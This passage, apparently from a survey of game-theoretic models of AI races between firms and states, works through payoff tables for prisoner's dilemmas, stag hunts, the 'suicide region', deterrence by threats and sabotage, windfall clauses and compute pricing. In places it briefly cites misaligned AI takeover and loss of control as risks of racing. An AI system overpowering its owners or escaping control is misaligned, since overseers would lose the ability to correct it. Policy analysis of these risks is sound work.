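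The METR pilot shows that competing companies will give the same outside evaluator access to their internal models. An evaluator with that access could compare the companies' speeds without passing any company's secrets to the others.

Rivals would also have to believe the evaluator. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

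Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. That matters less for pacing, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model the rival's response deters a lab from speeding up, and the evaluator only has to report the speed-up. Anthropic could end METR's access before speeding up, but rivals who knew that the access had ended could treat this as a warning.

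## Races between states, and the dispute over which game they are in

States have some of the same reasons to race as companies, but they also compete for military power, and no government above them can enforce a limit. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race to AGI between two countries such as the United States and China.

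### A choice between two speeds

In the RAND model, each of the two countries chooses either to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risks. It can't choose how much to accelerate. It also can't stop the race, because the model assumes that exactly one of the two will develop AGI.

The country that finishes first receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting its rival's technology. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as uncontrolled AGI, new weapons and war between great powers.

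Accelerating against a country at the baseline pace therefore raises the expected reward by

(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game. In the example below, A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, so the gain is 24.

| | c = 10 | c = 40 |
|---|---|---|
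| T (accelerates alone) | 74 | 44 |
| R (both at baseline) | 60 | 60 |
| P (both accelerate) | 50 | 20 |
| S (at baseline alone) | 26 | −4 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in both columns and would be one at any value of c. Because one accelerating country brings the full cost on both, a country that holds back alone worsens its odds without avoiding any danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country added to the risk. In the example, an extra cost of more than 24 would make holding back the best response to an accelerating rival.

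The result depends more on how much better it is to be first than second than on there being a single winner. With c at 10, the dilemma disappears once the second country receives more than about 67. It also disappears if, whatever the countries do, there is a 60 percent chance that they develop AGI together and share the rewards equally, because the gain from accelerating then falls from 24 to 9.6, which is less than c. If a country did better by being second, perhaps by copying the first, the baseline pace would be its best choice whatever its rival did.

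The restriction to two speeds also affects the result. Suppose each country could accelerate by any amount from 0 to 1, its odds changed in proportion to the difference between the two accelerations, and the shared cost was c times the square of the larger one. These assumptions reproduce the RAND payoffs when each country chooses either 0 or 1.

| Cost c | Game with two choices | Lowest stable acceleration | Payoff there | Payoff at full acceleration |
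|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | Prisoner's dilemma | 0.6 | 52.8 | 40 |
| 40 | Stag hunt | 0.3 | 56.4 | 20 |

In the second row, the two-choice game predicts full acceleration, but the countries could hold each other to 0.6 because a country that went further would lose more than it gained. In the third row, complete restraint is no longer stable, because a country that accelerates very slightly improves its odds and adds almost no danger. Both end up at 0.3 or higher, which still gives them most of the benefit of restraint.

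### Repetition and the approach of AGI

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and each country earns returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Cooperation is easier to sustain if careful development brings high returns before AGI, if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and if the advantage of being first is small.

If the interim returns are the same whatever the countries choose, a country that defects gains only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. When c is 10, the grim-trigger threat of permanent acceleration therefore keeps both countries at the baseline pace as long as the chance of AGI in any one round is below 10/24, or about 42 percent. A round is the time a country needs to notice a change and react, so a shorter monitoring lag helps states as it helps firms.

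Restraint is harder to maintain if both countries know that the chance will stay above 42 percent from a certain date on. They will accelerate from that date, so cooperation unravels as it does in any game with a known last round.

The repeated model leaves out the important possibility that acceleration makes AGI arrive sooner. In the model, acceleration changes which country is first and how dangerous the result is, but it does not change the chance that AGI arrives in a given round.

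Abraham and colleagues think the governments can get out of the race only if they agree that the danger outweighs the advantage of being first and each can confirm that the other is holding back. Narrowing the gap between first and second place would also help.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repeated play. Root begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which AGI might make possible), repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only in the last version, which adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

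### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models a state's decision whether to deploy AGI or risk letting its rival do so first, and concludes that a larger potential catastrophe would not restrain the race at all.

Write V for the value of AGI, π for the probability that it is safe, I for the cost of deploying it and D for the harm that a disaster would do to each state. The state that deploys second gets a share z of the value. The two states can then expect

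first: (1 − z)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: zπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Being first is better than being second whenever V is above the preemption threshold,

I/((1 − 2z)π).

But deployment is worth more than nothing to the first state only when V is above the survival threshold,

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − z)π).

Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region".

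Suppose that AGI has an even chance of being safe, that deploying it costs 10, that a disaster does each state 100 in harm, and that the first state to deploy gets all the benefit. Deploying first is better than letting a rival deploy if AGI is worth more than 20 (the preemption threshold), but a state expects to gain from deploying only if AGI is worth more than 120 (the survival threshold). If AGI is worth 80, the state that deploys first expects to lose 20 and its rival expects to lose 50. A state that believes its rival is about to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though it expects a loss. Doubling the harm from a disaster to 200 leaves the preemption threshold at 20 but raises the survival threshold to 220, so the suicide region between them grows.

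Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The harm from retaliation then doesn't cancel out, so it counts against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth more than 120, or more than 220 if the harm doubled.

The states also lose what they could have gained by waiting, because safety improves with time in Tan's model. If they waited until the probability of safe AGI had risen from 50 to 80 percent, an AGI worth 80 would bring the first state a gain of 34 and the second a loss of 20, for a combined gain of 14.

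This comparison between first and second place leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. Tan justifies this by assuming that the race is already underway and that each state takes its rival's acceleration as given. Without that assumption, the same payoffs produce all the familiar games. The table gives both states 0 if they both wait, and assumes that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first and only the first bears the cost.

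| Value of AGI | Deploys alone (T) | Both wait (R) | Both try (P) | Waits alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −55 | 0 | −52.5 | −50 | Waiting is always best |
| 80 | −20 | 0 | −35 | −50 | Stag hunt |
| 160 | 20 | 0 | −15 | −50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 300 | 90 | 0 | 20 | −50 | Deadlock |

If the winner takes everything, the suicide region is exactly where the game is a stag hunt. In that region, a state deploys only because it expects its rival to, and two states that trusted each other would both wait. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma above the survival threshold, where a state gains by deploying even if its rival waits.

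### Whether a warning shot would help

A "warning shot" is a limited AI disaster that leads people to take the risk of a larger one more seriously. Tan argues that a warning shot would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by imposing liability or sharing the prize. If both states only raised their estimate of D, the preemption threshold would not change.

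That argument holds for two states that are each certain the other will deploy. If they are uncertain, the disaster could matter a great deal. Suppose AGI is worth 160 and a warning shot raises both states' estimate of the harm from 100 to 200. The value of deploying alone then falls from 20 to −30. This changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, so an agreement to wait that was unstable before could now hold.

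A warning shot could also speed up the race if each state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Tan calls the extra reason to go first a "saviour premium", equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If a state puts its own chance of safe AGI at 60 percent and its rival's at 40 percent, doubling D from 100 to 200 raises the premium from 20 to 40. A premium of 20 already exceeds the cost of deploying in the example, so a state sure that its rival was about to deploy would go first even if AGI had no other value.

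Both states can hold this belief about each other, and at least one must be wrong. But in this example, even a state that trusts its own precautions would prefer that both states wait if AGI were worth less than about 83.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states in a race to superintelligence face a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They accept two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to protect their own survival. They then argue that these assumptions make racing more dangerous than its advocates admit, for three reasons:

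- **War.** A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack its rival's data centers and chip factories before the project was finished.
- **Loss of control.** A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. A system able to overpower rival armies could also overpower its owner.
- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country too. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

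A state that races alone thus wins much less than it hopes for. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, reverses these last two payoffs, but their argument requires them as given here.) With these numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be good enough even if it were far from perfect.

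In another example from the same paper, holding back requires much more trust. The United States believes there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would escape its control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build the technology if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about survival would take the 10 percent risk, and would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would do the same. The required trust therefore depends on how bad it is to race alone, and 10 compared with 2 is a large difference to assume.

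*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the view it opposes as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. The paper disputes this order in two ways. First, racing raises several risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. These risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who doubts one still has to consider the others. If each had an independent probability of 5 percent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent.

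Second, they question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and point out that a country's actions influence what its rivals do.

They also give three arguments on the other side. Earlier AGI would bring its benefits sooner. Alignment research may need more capable systems, to study and to do some of the work, so a slowdown could delay safety too. AI that improves itself could turn a short lead into a decisive one. The first and third arguments are reasons to value racing more, and the second is a reason to value restraint less.

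Grace (2026) argues more modestly in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. The participants are visibly racing, but this doesn't show that going fast is good for them, since they may be mistaken about what they would gain by winning.

### Which payoffs produce which game

The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), by a philosophy teacher, reduces the dispute to a few payoffs. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses the same amount. If the builder loses control, both suffer a loss, D. If both race, each is equally likely to build it first, and only the first system matters.

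Let q be the probability that the builder loses control. Racing alone is then worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is less than 0 when

q > W/(W + D).

Above that point, the game is a stag hunt. The probability of disaster must exceed 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is 9 times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more. By their own estimates, a mutual halt could therefore be stable if they regard losing control as more than 9 times as bad as winning is good.

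The loss from a rival's victory does not appear in this condition, because a state that knows its rival will pause has no such victory to fear. But the size of the loss still matters in two other ways, as the next table shows. The table uses the essay's formulas, with disaster counted as −100 and a loss that can differ from the gain. The last column shows how confident a state must be that its rival will hold back before holding back becomes its own better choice.

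| Value of winning | Chance of disaster | Loss if the rival wins | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 10 | 35 | 0 | 8 | −19 | Deadlock | Never enough |
| 50 | 10% | 50 | 35 | 0 | −10 | −55 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never enough |
| 50 | 40% | 10 | −10 | 0 | −28 | −46 | Stag hunt | 64% |
| 50 | 40% | 50 | −10 | 0 | −40 | −70 | Stag hunt | 75% |
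| 50 | 40% | 100 | −10 | 0 | −55 | −100 | Stag hunt | 82% |
| 100 | 40% | 100 | 20 | 0 | −40 | −100 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never enough |
| 50 | 60% | 50 | −40 | 0 | −60 | −80 | Stag hunt | 33% |

When the danger is low, a small loss turns the game into a deadlock, because the states would rather both race than both stop. The game remains a stag hunt under a larger loss if the danger is high, but the loss makes trust harder to justify. Whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on the value of winning and the chance of disaster.

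As in the RAND model, mutual racing remains stable partly because a second racer adds no danger. That would change if the loser's system could also cause a disaster, according to the essay author's reply to a reader. If winning were worth 50 and losing −50, and each system built carried its own independent risk of disaster above 50 percent, pausing would be the best choice whatever the rival did.

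The legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly apply the same kind of reasoning to the United States and China, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint at the frontier is the rational choice for each state. In the table's terms, this requires that racing alone is worth less than joint restraint and that each side has enough confidence in the other. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they address the second requirement by arguing that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development. Wagman likewise holds in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too, a condition that fits a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

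### Leads, hostility and safer technology

The two sides in these examples are equally strong. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give one state an initial lead and ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve both states' interests.

Each state either pauses to make its technology completely safe or races with a safety level s of 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Racing improves a state's odds as much as an extra lead of 0.15 would. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C to both states. Losing is worse when W is larger, so W partly reflects hostility. The parameter σ measures technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead determines who wins.

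Let P be a state's chance of winning if both pause. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/(1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1.

If its rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ (sW/(1 − s)) × (e^((1 − s)/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

The next table applies these formulas to five cases. In the first, the states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. Each of the other four cases changes one of these inputs or the risk from racing.

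| Case | Both race | Only the weaker state races | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level states | C below 1.59 | Never | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| Less hostility (W = 0.7) | Below 0.81 | Never | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | Below 0.76 | Never | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |
| Safer racing (5% risk) | Below 2.93 | Never | 2.93 to 5.16 | Above 5.16 |
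| One state leads by 0.2 | Below 1.35 | 1.35 to 3.56 | Never | Above 3.56 |

When states are less hostile to each other, a catastrophe doesn't have to be as harmful for a pause to be possible. Less hostility also lowered the risk in *Racing to the Precipice*. Uncertainty helps too, because skipping precautions then does less to improve a state's odds.

A state with a lead has less need to race, so once C passes 3.56 a joint pause is the only equilibrium, whereas evenly matched states would still need to trust each other. But when C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses while the weaker state races, raising its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion".

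Safer technology can tempt states into a race they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 2. If the risk is 15 percent, evenly matched states that trust each other can both pause and avoid the danger completely. If it is 5 percent, both race whether or not they trust each other. The safer technology therefore increases the danger for states that would have paused but reduces it for states that would have raced anyway.

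The case for a moratorium is somewhat easier to make in this model than in practice. A pause only delays the technology until it is safe, neither state loses anything by waiting, and one of them still wins. A real moratorium might last indefinitely, and then neither state would win. Roussel and colleagues also suggest adding a third option, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety. They expect this to be rational only under very specific conditions, although the graded version of the RAND game suggests that partial restraint could be stable over a wide range.

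Their evidence that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe is indirect. They cite open letters by researchers, American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. None of this evidence measures how the American or Chinese government weighs losing control of AI against losing the race.

### How the dilemma can return

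Those who expect a race anyway mostly dispute the inputs to these models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that falling months behind could mean being left behind permanently, and that any arms control agreement would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power. If they are right about its value, a state gains more by racing while others hold back. In the table of payoffs, doubling the value of winning from 50 to 100 restored the prisoner's dilemma.

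The fear of breakout, in which a rival builds the technology in secret, has a different effect. It lowers a state's confidence that the rival will hold back, so it can cause a race even in a stag hunt. Hunter Ash, whom the essay quotes, combines the two concerns. He argues that a state can't retaliate once its rival has secretly succeeded, so deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent. The essay's formula gives 50 percent only if winning is as good as disaster is bad. One reader thought some decision-makers might value winning that highly, since superintelligence could save them from aging and death.

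A decisive lead can put the state that holds it back in a prisoner's dilemma. An article in Lawfare compares the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line have good reason to cancel the race.

The lead matters mainly if it makes winning safer. In the row of the payoff table with a 40 percent chance of disaster and a gain and loss of 50, if the leader would win 90 percent of the time when both race, it should pause only if it is at least 84 percent confident that its rival will too. That threshold is up from 75 percent, but the game is still a stag hunt. If the lead also gives it time for more precautions that lower its own chance of disaster to 30 percent, racing alone is worth 5 and the leader is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

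The weaker state may have its own reason to refuse a deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. The payoff table counts joint restraint as 0 for both sides. If permanent second place were instead worth −15 to China, China would prefer racing alone, at −10, to keeping the agreement. The deal would then be a stag hunt for the United States and a prisoner's dilemma for China.

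Uncertainty about the danger can also bring the dilemma back. A government that considers a 10 percent and a 60 percent chance of disaster equally likely should act as if the chance were 35 percent. With a gain and loss of 50, the game is still barely a stag hunt, but the government needs to be 93 percent confident that its rival will pause before it does so itself.

A disagreement between governments is worse because, as with two firms that disagree about the hazard, the less worried side determines the outcome. The shared assessment that Abraham and colleagues call for must therefore include the least worried government.

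## Ways to make a slower pace hold

Actors that agree about the danger may still race, because each gains by going faster or fears that the others will speed up. Proposed remedies change what happens after someone cheats, which speeds the actors may choose, how much winning is worth, or who competes.

### Threats

In the speed example with two actors, each chooses a speed only once. Each chooses 2/3 and gets −0.44, although both would get 0.10 at a speed of 0.2. Suppose instead that they choose again every period, agree on a speed limit, and play grim trigger, which means that if either exceeds the limit, both go back to 2/3 forever.

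An actor that breaks a limit of 0.2 does best at a speed of 0.9, which earns it 0.59 for one period. By the formula for grim trigger, both keep to the limit if the discount factor δ is at least

(0.59 − 0.10)/(0.59 + 0.44) = 0.47.

For a limit of 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.26.

| Agreed limit | Payoff if both keep to it | Payoff from breaking it, for one period | Smallest δ that holds it |
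|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.16 |

A looser limit is easier to keep because loosening it reduces the gain from cheating much faster than it reduces the loss from a renewed race. The actors need the most patience to keep a complete stop, yet it is worth no more to them than a limit of 0.4.

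The discount factor applies to one period, which is the time an actor needs to notice a breach and respond. Suppose the race has an even chance of ending each year, and the actors care about nothing that happens afterward. A limit of 0.2 then holds if they respond within 13 months, and a limit of 0.4 if they respond within 23 months. If the race has an even chance of ending every three months, these times fall to about three and six months.

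Permanent punishment is risky when actors can misread each other, since one false alarm would start a race that never ends. A single period of racing can deter cheating if δ is at least 0.36 with a limit of 0.4, or at least 0.90 with a limit of 0.2.

In this example, adding actors makes the best common speed slightly easier to hold. The smallest δ that sustains it falls from 0.47 with two actors to 0.44 with three and 0.41 with five, because a race among five is much worse than a race between two. But every actor has to notice a breach and respond to it, and a larger group has more chances of a false alarm.

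The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that every period starts afresh, so a cheater loses its advantage as soon as its rival speeds up. If a lead lasted, cheating would be worth more, and the actors would need more patience or faster detection. The punishment also hurts the actor that carries it out, so after a breach both would be tempted to forgive and start again. An actor that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply.

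In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different deterrent. States would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, for example with cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on data centers. Sabotage can take away the gain from cheating before the cheater enjoys it, so it can deter even an impatient actor. In the example, an expected loss of more than 0.49 in the same period would deter cheating on a limit of 0.2, and a loss of more than 0.16 would deter cheating on a limit of 0.4.

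For a threat of sabotage to work, a state must discover its rival's project in time and be able to damage it, and the rival must believe that the state would risk retaliation. Sabotage could also start the war that restraint was meant to avoid. In Root's model of the United States and China, adding preemptive strikes made the competition worse. Companies can't lawfully use this threat.

### Commitments and common rules

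An actor might instead bind itself to a slower speed and hope that its rivals follow. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such commitments can make everyone better off in some environments. Gan finds that restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all companies. The next table gives Gan's results for three companies. Without restraint or a rule, each would put 50 percent of its computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 75 percent.

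| One company's research share | Response of the other two | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopt that share | Part of the common rule's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Under Gan's payoff formula, a company that cuts its share to 0.06 percent loses about a fifth of its expected payoff, while its rivals' payoffs more than double. Cutting its share to 10 percent lowers its expected payoff by a few percent at most. A company therefore loses little through moderate restraint in this scenario, but it has no selfish reason to cut as far as the common rule would.

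The two findings are compatible, because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare a commitment with no commitment, while Gan compares it with a common rule. The earlier example in which firms share a pool of resources shows both effects. Without a commitment, two firms each spend 21 percent of their resources on speed. If one firm makes the commitment that is best for it, which is to spend 17 percent, its rival drops to 20 percent. This raises the committed firm's expected payoff from 0.146 to 0.152 and its rival's to 0.194, and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 21 to 19 percent. The best common share is 9 percent, which would raise both payoffs to 0.235 and lower the probability of catastrophe to 9 percent, so the commitment achieves about a fifth of the reduction that the common share would.

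The models differ on whether rivals will slow down when one company does. In the shared-pool example they always do, but in Gan's model they respond to a small cut by speeding up if there are many companies and the prize is small. A promise of restraint is therefore more likely to spread among two or three companies than among five.

Rivals must also believe the promise to slow down. Anthropic had committed to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. A law is harder for a company to abandon, and it also binds the company's rivals.

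Gan argues that even a pledge by all the companies would fail unless it was binding, because each company would gain by speeding up again. This conclusion depends on each company choosing its speed only once. In the repeated speed example and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, rivals would respond to a broken pledge by racing, and that threat can keep companies from breaking it. Whether a voluntary agreement can work therefore depends on how quickly the companies would notice and respond to a breach.

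*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy too early, to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late, because they hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. A common rule that only delays deployment would help in the first case but do harm in the second.

### Changing what winning is worth

Actors race less if losing is less painful. Under a windfall clause, developers promise in advance to give a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this promise to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the actors.

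Write τ for the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Write d for how bad an actor considers the donation, compared with keeping the money, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. The clause then affects safety exactly as if enmity had fallen from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The table applies the formula to two actors with an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 and a d of 0.5.

| Share given away | Probability of disaster | Leader's payoff | Other actor's payoff |
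|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The leader gains by giving away most of the prize because doing so makes it much more likely to survive to collect the rest. Bova and colleagues find that joining benefits firms in a wide range of cases, most often when the competition is most dangerous.

The choice of causes matters because the clause doesn't improve safety if the actors see no value in the donations (d = 1). A leader that is already far enough ahead to take full precautions has no reason to sign. With a lead of 1, giving away 80 percent would lower its payoff from 1 to 0.6.

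Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no firm gives up its winnings alone. Collecting the money is a harder problem, because a company that had won such a prize might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

A smaller prize would also slow the race in Gan's main scenario. If the prize fell from three times the value of a company's other business to equal value, the racing companies would cut their research share from 50 to 8 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent.

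### Penalties and rewards

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, return to the race between safe and unsafe actors, but let a safe actor slow down a rival that has just played unsafe. Doing so also slows the safe actor somewhat. In practice, an actor might slow a rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to collaborate with it.

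In a short race where unsafe development is 50 percent faster, everyone is better off if all develop safely once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.33. Without sanctions, however, safe development spreads only when that probability exceeds 0.78. The next table shows how sanctions that slow both sides equally change the 0.78 threshold.

| Speed that each side loses | Disaster probability above which safe actors that impose sanctions prevail over unsafe ones |
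|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the sanction stops both racers completely, so playing unsafely no longer wins the prize. Strong sanctions can therefore work even when they harm the enforcer as much as the offender.

Someone still has to impose the penalties. An actor that plays safe and leaves enforcement to others does as well as an enforcer while nobody cheats. Enforcers can then die out, after which unsafe play returns and the population cycles among the strategies. A government regulator would avoid this problem because it does not compete in the race.

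Penalties that take little to impose and are very effective also suppress unsafe development where the risk is so low that all the developers would be better off taking it. Rewards avoid this problem in the model. A safe actor gives up some of its speed to make another safe actor faster, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge. If the giver loses 1.5 and the recipient gains 3, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44. Actors that accept rewards without giving any always do better than the givers, so givers remain rare, but they help safe play spread.

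Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is and strong penalties when the risk is clearly high. The case for rewards is less convincing if the danger depends on the speed of the whole field, because rewards in their model make safe actors faster and a disaster harms only the actor that took the risk.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how job candidates already reward AI companies for responsible practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Amodei heads Anthropic, so he is describing his own company's influence, and a practice that attracts staff may be much easier to copy than a slower pace.

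The same four researchers later studied voluntary agreements with sanctions. Actors could promise to play safe or decline to, and only those that broke a promise were punished. In short races, this arrangement avoided the over-regulation that penalties for everyone could cause. It works less well against shared danger, because an actor that refuses to sign can still endanger those that do.

### The price of computing power

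Governments could also tax computing power to make fast development more expensive, or subsidize developers so they can afford more safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models actors that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves an actor's chance of winning but can make the system harder to keep safe.

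The effect of the price depends on three numbers. The first two, α and β, measure how strongly safety and performance respond to the computing power spent on each. The third, θ, measures how much safety suffers as performance improves. For identical actors, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

θ > α/β.

Suppose that α and β are both one half and an actor quadruples its spending on both safety and performance, which doubles its performance. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by half, so cheap computing power is dangerous and a tax would help. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 41 percent, and a tax would make the race less safe. Jensen and colleagues give no estimate of θ for advanced AI, so under this model a government would need to estimate it before setting a tax.

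They also consider lowering the price for only one actor. A large enough subsidy makes a safe outcome almost certain, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favored actor can focus on safety. A smaller subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, because it lets the actor improve its performance faster than its safety while the rivals are still close enough to compete.

Favoring the most careful actor does not reliably make the race safer. It helps if the rival believes that safety is extremely easy and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the actors differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, subsidizing the less worried one is often safer, because a lead relieves the pressure on that actor to cut corners, and its cautious rival won't cut many corners to catch up.

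Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of values but did not prove these results in general. The result for very large subsidies assumes that actors value better performance only because it helps them win. An actor that wanted powerful AI sooner for its own sake might keep rushing after its rivals had dropped out.

### Changing who competes

A subsidy that drives out every rival is a form of consolidation. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among fewer firms shifts spending from speed to safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda recommends both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

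This advice depends on where the danger comes from. In Polborn's earlier model, where the most reckless actor endangers everyone even if it loses, a merger that leaves two competitors raises the risk. The risk would fall only if a single developer remained. That developer would also have enormous economic and political power, which none of these models includes as a downside.

**A cautious public project.** Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a government project designed for safety could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. In the shared-pool example, it matters whether the project replaces a firm or adds a competitor. Suppose it has the same resources as each of two private firms and spends 10 percent of them on speed:

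- If it replaces one of the firms, the other cuts its spending on speed from 21 to 18 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 21 to 15 percent.
- If it joins as a third competitor, the private firms raise their spending to 23 percent because they are less likely to win. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 20 percent.

If each of the two private firms also gained half the value of the prize when the public project won safely, they would cut their spending to 20 percent even with the extra competitor. A public project would therefore do more to slow the race if it shared its results. The main difficulty is keeping the project cautious, since a government that feared a foreign rival might make it race too.

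**Sharing knowledge.** In the model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the lagging state gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology under a system that restricts nuclear weapons.

An agreement to pay the weaker state for its restraint is fragile, because the leader can stop paying once its rival is too far behind to catch up. Sharing knowledge keeps the weaker state able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honoring the agreement. The arrangement can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

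When the rewards of being first are high, however, a deal works only if the gap between the leader and the state behind it is neither too large nor too small. A leader far ahead has little need for a deal, and a state close behind would rather try to overtake. The agreement also leaves the leader with the most powerful technology, so Salib's objection to a deal that keeps China permanently in second place applies here too.

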